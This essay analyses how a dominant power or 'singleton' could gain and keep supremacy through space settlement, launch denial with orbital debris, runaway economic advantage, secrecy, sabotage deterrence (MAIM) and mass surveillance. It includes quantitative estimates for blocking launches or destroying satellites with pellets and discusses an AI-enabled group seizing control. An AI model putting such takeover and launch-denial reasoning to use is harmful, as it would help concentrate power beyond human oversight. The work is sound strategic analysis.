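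A country with 60 per cent of world output that claims 60 per cent of the solar system has not increased its lead. To reach 99 per cent, it would need winner-takes-all conditions, in which a modest early advantage brings nearly everything. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether such conditions exist. He points out that other countries might foresee the result and refuse to allow it, though the leader might be able to promise credibly to respect their sovereignty.

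Exponential growth could produce such conditions. Suppose two actors send out identical self-copying industries, and both expand until they use up a shared stock of material. If one starts L years earlier and each industry doubles every T years, the earlier one ends up 2^(L/T) times as large.

| Head start | Leader's share if industry doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
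| One month | 51% | 67% |
| One year | 67% | 99.98% |
| Five years | 97% | Practically everything |

If industry in space doubled every month, a one-year lead would be decisive. A rival could still make up for a late start by investing more at the outset, but after five doublings it would have to invest 32 times as much. It could also attack while the leader's industry was still small, which would be most of the time. In a 2013 calculation, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg found that dismantling Mercury and turning it into solar collectors might take 31 years, with nearly all of the material extracted in the last four. On that timeline, other countries would have decades to object, if they recognised what was being built.

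Even a permanent lead may not give a singleton supremacy. If it owns 90 per cent of the solar system, the others still have a tenth of the sun's output, which is over 200 million times the energy that reaches Earth. They could never match the singleton, but they could easily build a weapon that takes a fixed amount of energy. To rule out such weapons, the singleton would have to take almost everything or control what the others do with their share.

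### Who could go first

In 2025, the American company SpaceX made about half of the world's orbital launches and carried most of the mass sent to orbit, while China made more than a quarter of the launches. An essay in The Space Review calls SpaceX a bottleneck for everyone else and argues that the large satellite networks now filling low orbit are crowding out scientific missions to the Moon and Mars. Space Foundation's *What You Missed on the Vector Episode 29* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of American launches leave from two sites, where operations increasingly block one another.

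SpaceX's lead is commercial, however, and gives the United States limited power to keep rivals out of orbit. About ten states, including Iran and North Korea, can launch satellites on their own rockets. If SpaceX refused to carry a Chinese payload, China would use one of its own. The United States could delay countries without good rockets, perhaps by many years, by restricting what SpaceX carries, but it could not stop China without attacking Chinese launch sites.

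International law forbids part of what Davidson describes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives all states free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies, and Article II bars nations from appropriating them by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones. Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, but this seems inconsistent with Article II if the country claims most of the solar system.

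The country might avoid claiming territory. *Return to the Moon* (2026), an analysis on a Harvard law journal's site, shows how other treaty articles let a state keep part of the lunar surface to itself in practice. The state has jurisdiction over its own equipment and people, it may build stations and control access to them by requiring advance notice of visits, and other states must consult it before doing anything that might interfere with its work. In a scenario from the Open Lunar Foundation's *Regulation Without Appropriation*, the first operator to reach a crater takes the best ice deposits for a temporary project, and after five or fifty years the zone is effectively its territory.

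Private companies' right to own what they find in space is also disputed. *Star Wars*, by Common Wealth, a British think tank that wants space to remain a commons, notes that the treaty can be read as banning either all appropriation or only appropriation by states. Since 2015, the United States has allowed its citizens to own the resources they extract.

None of this would bind a singleton. A state can leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and no body enforces it. The treaty matters more while an actor is still trying to become dominant, because a rule that everyone accepted would make an attempt to seize control obvious early, while others could still respond.

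### Keeping everyone else on Earth

An actor might try to get into space first and then block others from following. Fin Moorhouse examines one way to do this in *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note on whether orbiting debris could trap people on Earth.

Debris might accumulate without anyone intending it. Moorhouse models the number of objects in low orbit, N, with the equation dN/dt = L − λN + βN². Launches add L objects a year, a fraction λ of the objects leaves orbit each year, and collisions create new debris in proportion to N², because doubling the number of objects also doubles the number of things each one can hit. N can stabilize only if L is at most λ²/(4β). With the values he takes from the literature (λ = 0.05 and β = 10^−6), that limit is 625 objects a year, and about 3,000 went up in 2024. At that rate, the model predicts runaway growth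 in debris, known as Kessler syndrome. The model is crude, though, and more detailed ones suggest that orbits can hold more than this.

Such a runaway would be very bad for satellites but would hardly affect a spacecraft only passing through. A rocket leaving Earth spends about 500 seconds in the crowded band, while a satellite stays there for years. The expected number of fatal collisions on the way out is E = nσvT, where n is the density of dangerous debris, σ the area the rocket presents, v the relative speed and T the time in the band. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). At present E is about 5 × 10^−7, or one lost rocket in two million.

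Someone who wanted to block launches would do better to carry up pellets about a millimetre across and scatter them. Moorhouse calculates that M kilograms of pellets would give an E of about 1.7 × 10^−7 × M, if every pellet that hit a rocket destroyed it.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | Practically certain |
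| After a very severe accidental runaway | 0.25 | 78% |
| 6,000 tonnes of pellets added | 1 | 36% |
| 58,000 tonnes | 10 | 0.005% |
| 580,000 tonnes | 100 | Practically none |

The masses in the last two rows are ten times those in Moorhouse's note because the note converts 5.8 × 10^8 kilograms into 58,000 tons instead of 580,000. The correction strengthens his sceptical conclusion. By his formula, the pellets carried by 40 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would still let more than a third of rockets through, though he suggests that this many might make leaving Earth vastly expensive. Reducing the share that get through to one in 22,000 would take nearly 400 flights. The world launched about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024.

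Shielding would make the attacker's job harder still. A thin outer sheet shatters a fast pellet into a cloud of fragments, which a second wall can stop because they hit it over a much larger area. Moorhouse estimates that stopping a one-centimetre projectile would take 0.66 centimetres of aluminium behind such a sheet, compared with 4.6 centimetres in a plain wall. Rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99 of every 100 pellets, an attacker who had put up 580,000 tonnes would be back to an average of one fatal collision per launch. Moorhouse is unsure how well shields would stop pellets of a material chosen to pierce them, but thinks it more likely than not that the escaping rockets would eventually win.

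The attacker would face other problems. The smallest grains fall out of orbit within months or days, so it would need to keep replacing them. Hundreds of launches carrying sand would be hard to disguise, and launch sites are easy to bomb. The pellets would also destroy the attacker's own satellites and endanger its later launches. Moorhouse considers launching the debris from a base on the Moon, since lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a tenth as much energy as getting it from the ground into low Earth orbit. But anything thrown from the Moon swings past the Earth and out again unless something slows it down. Vehicles could carry the debris and brake, but then the attacker would be limited by its supply of vehicles, just as it would be on Earth.

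He also asks why anyone would bother. The attacker would first have to launch a craft able to build a whole civilisation by itself, then hold off everyone else while the debris went up. An actor strong enough to do that could probably have taken over the Earth directly. Its rivals could spoil the plan by getting something into space that could delay the first craft, even if they couldn't launch a civilisation of their own.

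Debris may be more useful to a rival than to a singleton, because a society that could never outbuild the singleton might still be able to destroy the satellites it uses to watch the Earth. By the same formula, ten tonnes of pellets would hit each square metre of a satellite about once a year. If only one hit in a hundred were fatal, 1,000 tonnes would destroy a typical small satellite in about a year, and seven Starship flights could carry that much.

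Moorhouse left out the methods that would suit a singleton best, which are sabotaging launch sites, shooting rockets down as they climb, and attacking them from orbit. He says these could prove far more effective than debris. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter account of the same work, he adds that armed forces have very probably studied the question already, because stopping a nuclear missile in its first minutes is much the same problem. Low orbit has no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint, as he puts it, since rockets can leave from almost anywhere in almost any direction. But rockets are conspicuous, so an agency with uncontested military force could probably stop nearly every unauthorised launch of a large one.

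Small payloads may be harder to control. In 2018 Japan put a three-kilogram satellite into orbit with a rocket that weighed 2.6 tonnes, about as much as a large van. A rocket like that could not carry any self-copying industry that anyone knows how to build, but nobody knows how small such an industry could become. A rival could also hide its machines in the cargo of a permitted flight. Moorhouse guesses that concealing a destructive device in a rocket's payload would be too easy today. A singleton that let its subjects use space would therefore have to inspect what they sent there, and its inspectors would have to recognise machines that could start a self-copying industry, even when packed with mining equipment.

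### After settlement has spread

The singleton could stop worrying about departures once its own settlers held everything a departing rival could reach. That would take a very long time, since a probe travelling at half the speed of light needs about 150,000 years to reach the far edge of our galaxy. A faster probe launched later could also overtake it. If the singleton's fleet leaves at half the speed of light and a rival's leaves a thousand years later at nine tenths, the rival takes the lead 1,250 years into its own flight, about 1,100 light years out, and reaches everything beyond that point first. The singleton could rely on its head start only if its probes were nearly as fast as physics allows.

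How long early claims would last depends on whether a settled star system is easier to defend or to attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises a paper in which William MacAskill considers the case where defence is much easier. Whoever held each system at the start could then, in principle, hold it indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill does not claim to know that defence would have the advantage.

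The main reason to expect control of space to close the last route for rivals is the distance between stars. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so an attacker has to send everything it needs on a journey of years, using information that is already years old. The defender can draw on the whole energy output of its star. If it keeps its industry in millions of separate pieces that occasionally change course, an attacker can't know where to aim.

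Speed favours the attacker. A one-tonne projectile at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3,300 megatons of TNT, over 60 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The defender sees the launch only when its light arrives. From the nearest star, a projectile at half the speed of light gives about four years' warning, but one at 99 per cent gives about two weeks, which is too little time to move a planet out of the way. An attacker might therefore easily destroy settlements that depend on planets, but find scattered machines nearly impossible to conquer.

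Distances within the solar system are far shorter, and Deudney expects colonization there to be dangerous. Colonies on different worlds would develop different interests, and perhaps different kinds of people, and would control enormous amounts of energy. A society could use the same technology to deflect an asteroid from the Earth or to direct one towards it.

An advantage for defence would therefore help a singleton keep what it has, but it would equally protect a rival that got away. If one unauthorised ship reached a distant star and had a few decades to build, the singleton might never be able to remove it. Under Bostrom's strict definition, an independent colony within reach means there is no singleton. The older power might still be safe at home, behind defences as strong as the colony's, but it would have lost its supremacy over everything it could reach. A stronger advantage for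 defence therefore makes it more important for a singleton to prevent anyone from leaving unsupervised.

The singleton's own colonists are also a risk. An order takes over four years to reach the nearest star, and the reply takes as long to return. No central government could administer a settlement with that delay. If the singleton wants its colonies to stay subordinate, it has to build loyalty into the colonists before they leave.

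### Rules that travel with the settlers

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes sending a superintelligent monitor with every colonising probe to enforce the rules on arrival. The aim is to prevent "galactic anarchy", in which nobody can enforce a bargain between distant settlements. One party might keep its side of a deal for two million years before learning that the other had cheated. Nobody could raise taxes for shared purposes such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

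It takes the idea from a supplement on space to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement deals mostly with property, and proposes distributing claims to space resources broadly and letting people trade them, possibly after a waiting period. It also considers releasing the claims in stages, for example a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. One concern it raises is that people who expect the future to go to whoever has the most bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for power instead of reducing the danger.

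Broad ownership would at first make it harder for any one settler to become a rival, but trade could undo that. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small number of people controlled much of the country's industry. If settlers sold their galaxies in the same way, a few owners would hold the resources that a rival needs. A singleton could cap what anyone may own or forbid sales, but it would then have to check who really controlled each nominal owner's property.

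Simon Lermen had disputed the premise of such schemes some months earlier, in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). He thought that people who expect shares in AI companies to become exchangeable for moons and galaxies lacked imagination about how much superintelligence would change, and he doubted that property rights would survive it at all. His objection is strong against anyone who assumes that today's courts and contracts will carry over, but it has less force against a scheme with its own enforcer on every probe, because property lasts as long as somebody is able and willing to defend it. The scheme then depends on the enforcer staying loyal to the rules, millions of years and perhaps millions of light years from anyone who could correct it.

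## Does a leader's advantage grow or shrink if others are left alone?

Control of chips, factories or orbit gives a singleton time. It needs to keep that control only until nobody can catch up if its lead widens by itself, but indefinitely if the lead would otherwise shrink. Since 1945, leads have often shrunk. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely because they could adopt methods that others had already worked out. Some writers think advanced AI could make leads widen instead.

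### When the larger economy grows faster

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson argues that AGI could change this by making growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy today can use its output to buy more machines, but it can't buy more people. With AGI, it could turn output into AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers.

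Growth accelerates if extra workers also improve the technology, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. More workers alone would not have this effect. Binder's automated economy, which keeps building the same machines with the same technology, has a constant doubling time. Davidson sees good reason to expect acceleration, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

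He illustrates the argument with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows the results for two economies with starting outputs of 60 and 40, with k = 0.001.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share | Larger one's growth rate |
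|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must fail before then. Until it does, the smaller economy follows the same curve eight years and four months behind. The lead in years stays the same, but it produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. Davidson gives a similar example in which one economy is 50 per cent larger than another. At today's growth of 3 per cent, that is a lead of about 14 years. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as the other economy.

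By the same reasoning, if the larger economy in the table stopped growing at 1,500 because it had run out of energy or things to invent, the smaller one would reach 1,000 by year 24 and catch up four months later. Accelerating growth would therefore give the leader about eight years to make its position permanent, perhaps by claiming the resources of space. By year 16 the smaller economy has also nearly tripled, so it may be able to afford weapons that it could not at the start.

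### Trade and self-sufficiency

The two economies in the table are sealed off from each other. Countries that trade grow together, so Davidson thinks the argument should apply to trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with it, its share would fall to about 1 per cent in 13 years under the formula with the same k. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must first have more than half of world output.

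Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have over 70 per cent, and a similar rise would give China about two thirds. The British precedent is weak, since the rise took four centuries and other countries still produced 92 per cent of world output at the end.

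By Davidson's rounded figures, an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would start with 50.5 per cent of world output, and would lose its majority if even Australia left. Its members might also distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country needn't worry because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second reply works only for an agency that governs, so a singleton that left its members to run their own affairs would need another way to stop a majority of them from combining against it.

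No country makes everything it needs, so a bloc that stopped trading would suffer at first. Davidson imagines that everyone's output might fall to a third of its previous level. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if output doubled every year or every week.

His formula implies that timing matters a great deal. An economy of 60 that fell to 20 would need 33 years to recover, because it would also grow more slowly. If it waited until its output had reached 1,500, it would recover from the same proportional fall in 16 months. But other countries would by then have had 16 years to learn its methods through trade.

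Davidson suggests that the leader could also avoid a fall in output by withdrawing from trade gradually, so that its growth only slowed. Or it could use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead. Companies such as ASML would have bargaining power too, since they could demand a large share of the gains or wait for another customer. Still, this objection mainly means that the leader would have to give up more to outgrow the world, which it might do if it valued supremacy enough.

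### Why the lead might leak away

Copying is usually easier than discovering, and Davidson finds this objection much harder to answer. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to reason. He thinks the announcement alone, with its graph of performance against computing time, made such systems much easier for others to reproduce.

In the example, the smaller economy is more than eight years behind. If copying reduced the lag to one year, the larger economy's share in year 16 would be 71 per cent instead of 93. The leader would still be ahead, but the rest of the world's economy would be 40 per cent as large and close behind in technology.

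Preventing the leading country's technology from spreading would take a concerted effort, because its companies would profit from spreading it. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, the buyer gets a useful machine, and other German companies may learn how to build it. The American company charges for the machine but not for what the others learn. The sale can make both countries richer while reducing the American share of future output. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to forbid many such sales, or somehow make foreigners pay for the knowledge as well.

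Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether anyone will make that effort. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough, or that its people would accept being poorer in order to exclude other democracies. He thinks a small group might make the effort if it had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. An alliance led by the United States might also do it to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending its chip controls to AGI itself, and a Chinese alliance might do the reverse.

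Even if outgrowing the world required no government abroad, either group would still need a lot of control over companies in its own territory.

A single company might find the coordination easier, since it can decline sales that would help competitors. But it would have to obtain more physical capital than the rest of the world before another company matched its AI. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves once a month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If copying took a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He considers success unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

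### Could a secretive project stop the leaks?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a project can pull ahead of all others without discovering more than the rest combined. In his model, each project can use all published discoveries plus those it has kept secret.

For example, suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none. Each of the other nine makes ten, publishes five and hides five. The leader gains access to 57 discoveries a year, its own 12 plus the 45 that the others publish. Each of the others gains access to only 50, its own ten plus the 40 that the other eight publish. The leader's advantage grows by seven discoveries a year, even though the other nine together make 90 discoveries a year and it makes only 12.

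The leader loses its advantage if the nine share everything with one another and nothing with the leader, because they gain 90 discoveries a year while it gains 12. Kokotajlo expects such a coalition to be harder to form than an embargo on goods, because AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

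Kokotajlo also argues that if AI made technical progress ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because people and institutions would still leak at their usual pace. A three-year lead at ten times the speed, or a lead of about four months at a hundred times, would be worth 30 years of progress in the industrial era. He thinks a lead of that size has sometimes been decisive, and believes Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. On this basis he gives at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future, though he describes his case as an argument by analogy.

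Some historical evidence supports each side. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but failed. In 1789 Samuel Slater left for America having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine, and within a few years he was running a mill in Rhode Island. Kokotajlo thinks Britain failed because a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project would.

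A project staffed by AI might leak even less. It would have no employees who could be bribed or take its methods to a competitor. If its AI was much better than anyone else's, that AI would probably also be good at stopping hackers. But a thief who copied the AI would get the whole research staff at once, so a leak could be far more damaging.

Secrecy also doesn't help with products that the leader sells. How fast others could copy them would depend on how good their own AI was. If the leader's research ran at a hundred times human speed, and human engineers needed two years to take apart one of its robots and build their own, the leader would make 200 years of progress before they finished. If their AI let them work 20 times as fast, they would finish in about five weeks, and the leader would make ten years of progress in that time. A large gap in AI could therefore protect the leader's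 other technology, but the protection would weaken as the gap closed.

### RAND's model

Davidson's formula makes the larger economy grow faster by construction. In his RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) allows a lead to either widen or close. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The leader need not be able to coerce anyone.

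The model tracks three main gaps between a leading and a following bloc.

| Gap | What widens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| x, the quality of AI technology | The leader learns from using AI more widely (β) | Copying and research by the follower (a) |
| z, how widely the economy uses AI | Better AI is worth using more (ρ) | Imitation and saturated markets (b), or a shortage of hardware |
| h, the hardware available to run AI | The leader reinvests its higher income (μ) | Investment by the follower and the spread of know-how (c) |

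Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal. The letters in brackets are yearly rates. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the first two gaps follow dx/dt = βz − ax and dz/dt = ρx − bz. They close if ab > βρ and widen if ab < βρ.

For example, if copying and imitation would each close a gap at 20 per cent a year, ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01, and the lead shrinks at about 10 per cent a year. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the lead grows at about 10 per cent a year. Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel. Greater use improves the leader's AI, which leads to still more use, and this happens faster than diffusion can close the gap.

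The rate a can also be negative. A larger technology gap then grows faster, as it would if the leader's AI did AI research better than the follower's. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Because b is always positive, the lead always widens in this case.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware can run, and reinvesting income becomes decisive. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap closes only if a(c − μ) > βμ and a + c > μ. With a and c at 0.2 and β at 0.5, the gap closes if μ is 0.03 and widens if it is 0.08, which correspond roughly to spending 3 and 8 per cent of national income on AI hardware. Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the leader from a poorer follower that can't afford to build as much.

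### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He let β and ρ vary anywhere from zero to one because no evidence narrows them down. He gave the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, and had capital adjust either quickly or slowly. He ran 500 simulated histories of 20 years for each of the eight combinations.

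In about 21 per cent of the 4,000 runs, the gaps were closing. In about 28 per cent they were widening, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the leader then spent 10 per cent of its income on hardware, it would spend at least ten times the follower's entire output.

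| Head start | Runs with a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common, but the gaps closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs however long the head start was. A lead of any size will eventually fade if diffusion is stronger than the leader's feedback loops.

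Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the hundredfold gap in 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove it in only two. The runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others usually took longer.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw *a* evenly between −0.50 and 0.30. That choice gave about five eighths of the runs a self-feeding technology gap from the start. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, only about 5 per cent ended with a hundredfold gap. By the model's conditions, all the runs in which the gaps closed must be among those 1,500. For anyone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, the model is therefore evidence that leads usually close or widen slowly.

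Even the strength of the explosion depends on a guess about diffusion. To find a plausible upper limit, Sytsma started from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He then assumed that half of this progress would matter for the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. That last fraction is nearly the same quantity that Davidson says he doesn't know, so he can't use the model to settle the question.

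### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also asked whether the follower could stop a widening lead. He reran the histories that ended with a hundredfold gap, and had the follower respond as soon as the leader was five times as rich. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, so its AI improves more slowly and its income buys less hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

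| Response | Strength | Hundredfold gap prevented if the technology gap feeds itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When a lead was self-feeding, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower used it early, but this share fell quickly if the follower waited. Once the lead had reached fivefold, even strong denial rarely stopped it, and when it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Without a self-feeding technology gap, strong denial worked almost as well at a fivefold gap as it did earlier. Sytsma's conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully therefore fits an intelligence explosion best.

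If we accept the model, a singleton with a self-reinforcing lead could relax its controls after a few years, because its subjects could do little to slow it down. Without such a lead, the singleton might have to keep control of chokepoints indefinitely, because a follower could still use them against it.

Several of the model's assumptions make large gaps easier to produce. The rates stay constant for 20 years, so a self-reinforcing technology gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would instead level off at a very large but finite size. The main version of the model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. He shows that a decisive lead remains possible without this assumption, although its timing would probably change.

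The model has only two blocs, one kind of product and one kind of hardware, and doesn't represent trade between the blocs in detail. It assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. It also leaves out alliances and wars, which is a serious omission here. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. A country with a hundredfold lead in income might eventually be able to pay for defences against such weapons, but the lead alone wouldn't remove the threat.

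### Would rivals let the leader get that far?

A government that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to attack while it still could. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage the project by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, destroying its data centres, and that expecting this would deter every state from trying.

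*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, describes MAIM as combining limits on AI development at home with threats of sabotage abroad. It compares this to an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That agreement assumes that outsiders can see when AI reaches a certain level and stop it there, and MAIM seems to need the same assumption.

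Critics doubt that outsiders could see this reliably. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal suggests. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the scheme's effect on relations between the United States and China. RAND critics argue in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a balance of this kind "could be highly unstable". Each side would be almost paranoid about the other and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. Both would also have a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack.

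False alarms would be a problem even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid for dominance in a given year. Suppose also that monitors notice nine real bids out of ten, but raise an alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. A government could wait for stronger evidence, but if growth is accelerating, it might not have much time. In Davidson's example, the larger economy's share of output rises from 69 per cent in year 10, when its rivals might still be able to stop it, to 93 per cent in year 16.

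Secrecy makes this worse. It would protect a leader from copying, but it would also hide how close the leader is to dominance, and a worried rival may assume the worst. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that states could rely on threats of sabotage.

Defenders of MAIM reply that the alternative is worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression when they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. It adds that mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too, and that norms adapt to strategic realities. This is a reasonable defence of a state's right to make the threat, but it doesn't answer the objection that the state may not know when to carry it out.

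Sabotage could end an aspiring singleton's chance of securing its lead, even if the economics were entirely in its favour. Davidson deliberately leaves out what others might do by force. To stay safe until its lead was secure, a leader would need to hide its progress, defend its data centres or persuade its rivals that it would leave them alone.

Once a leader had disarmed everyone else, it could sabotage their projects without fear of retaliation. But a defeated society trying to rebuild its strength would have a strong reason to hide its projects.

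## How closely would people have to be watched?

A singleton that controls chips, factories or launch sites still has to find the people who try to get around its controls. This is easiest if they need something as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant, and hardest if they can use things most homes already have.

### A bomb made of glass and metal

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers an extreme case he calls "easy nukes". After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

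Szilard might have tried to keep the method secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would eventually have made the same discovery.

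The government could also have tried to control the materials for the bombs, by banning glassmaking and confiscating batteries. But existing glass would have remained available for a long time, people would have hidden batteries, and hardly any civilisation can do without metal. To enforce the ban, the police would have needed paid informers, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. When the materials are this common, controlling them requires the same surveillance of individuals as policing the bombs.

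Punishment would not have been enough either. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy at least eight cities.

The hypothesis in his title is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is more sceptical. He doubts that technology is moving the world towards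 easy nukes, and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Policing people and restraining states

Bostrom distinguishes two abilities that the world now lacks. Preventive policing is the ability to stop any individual or small group before they can carry out a very serious crime. Global governance is the ability to reliably solve the gravest problems between states, even when states have strong reasons not to cooperate.

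If individuals could easily make nuclear weapons, stopping them would take preventive policing. Global governance matters more in a scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", where navies could easily track missile submarines and nobody could detect a missile launch, so whichever superpower attacked first would survive. Watching citizens wouldn't reduce this danger, because it comes from governments. A world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

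Some dangers call for both abilities. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens closely would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

A singleton supplies global governance almost by definition, at least where its own supremacy is at stake. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower, able to impose its will in an emergency, would be enough to provide it. But an agency that can defeat any army can't necessarily stop one person from building a weapon with a battery. It might leave that job to the societies beneath it and inspect only their police forces, which would keep its own staff small. But it would still have to overrule any society that wanted less surveillance, and so settle one of the most important questions about how a society governs itself.

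An AI-run agency with backups all over the world could survive the loss of many cities. But an agency that ruled by controlling a few chip factories and launch sites might lose them all to the same eight bombs.

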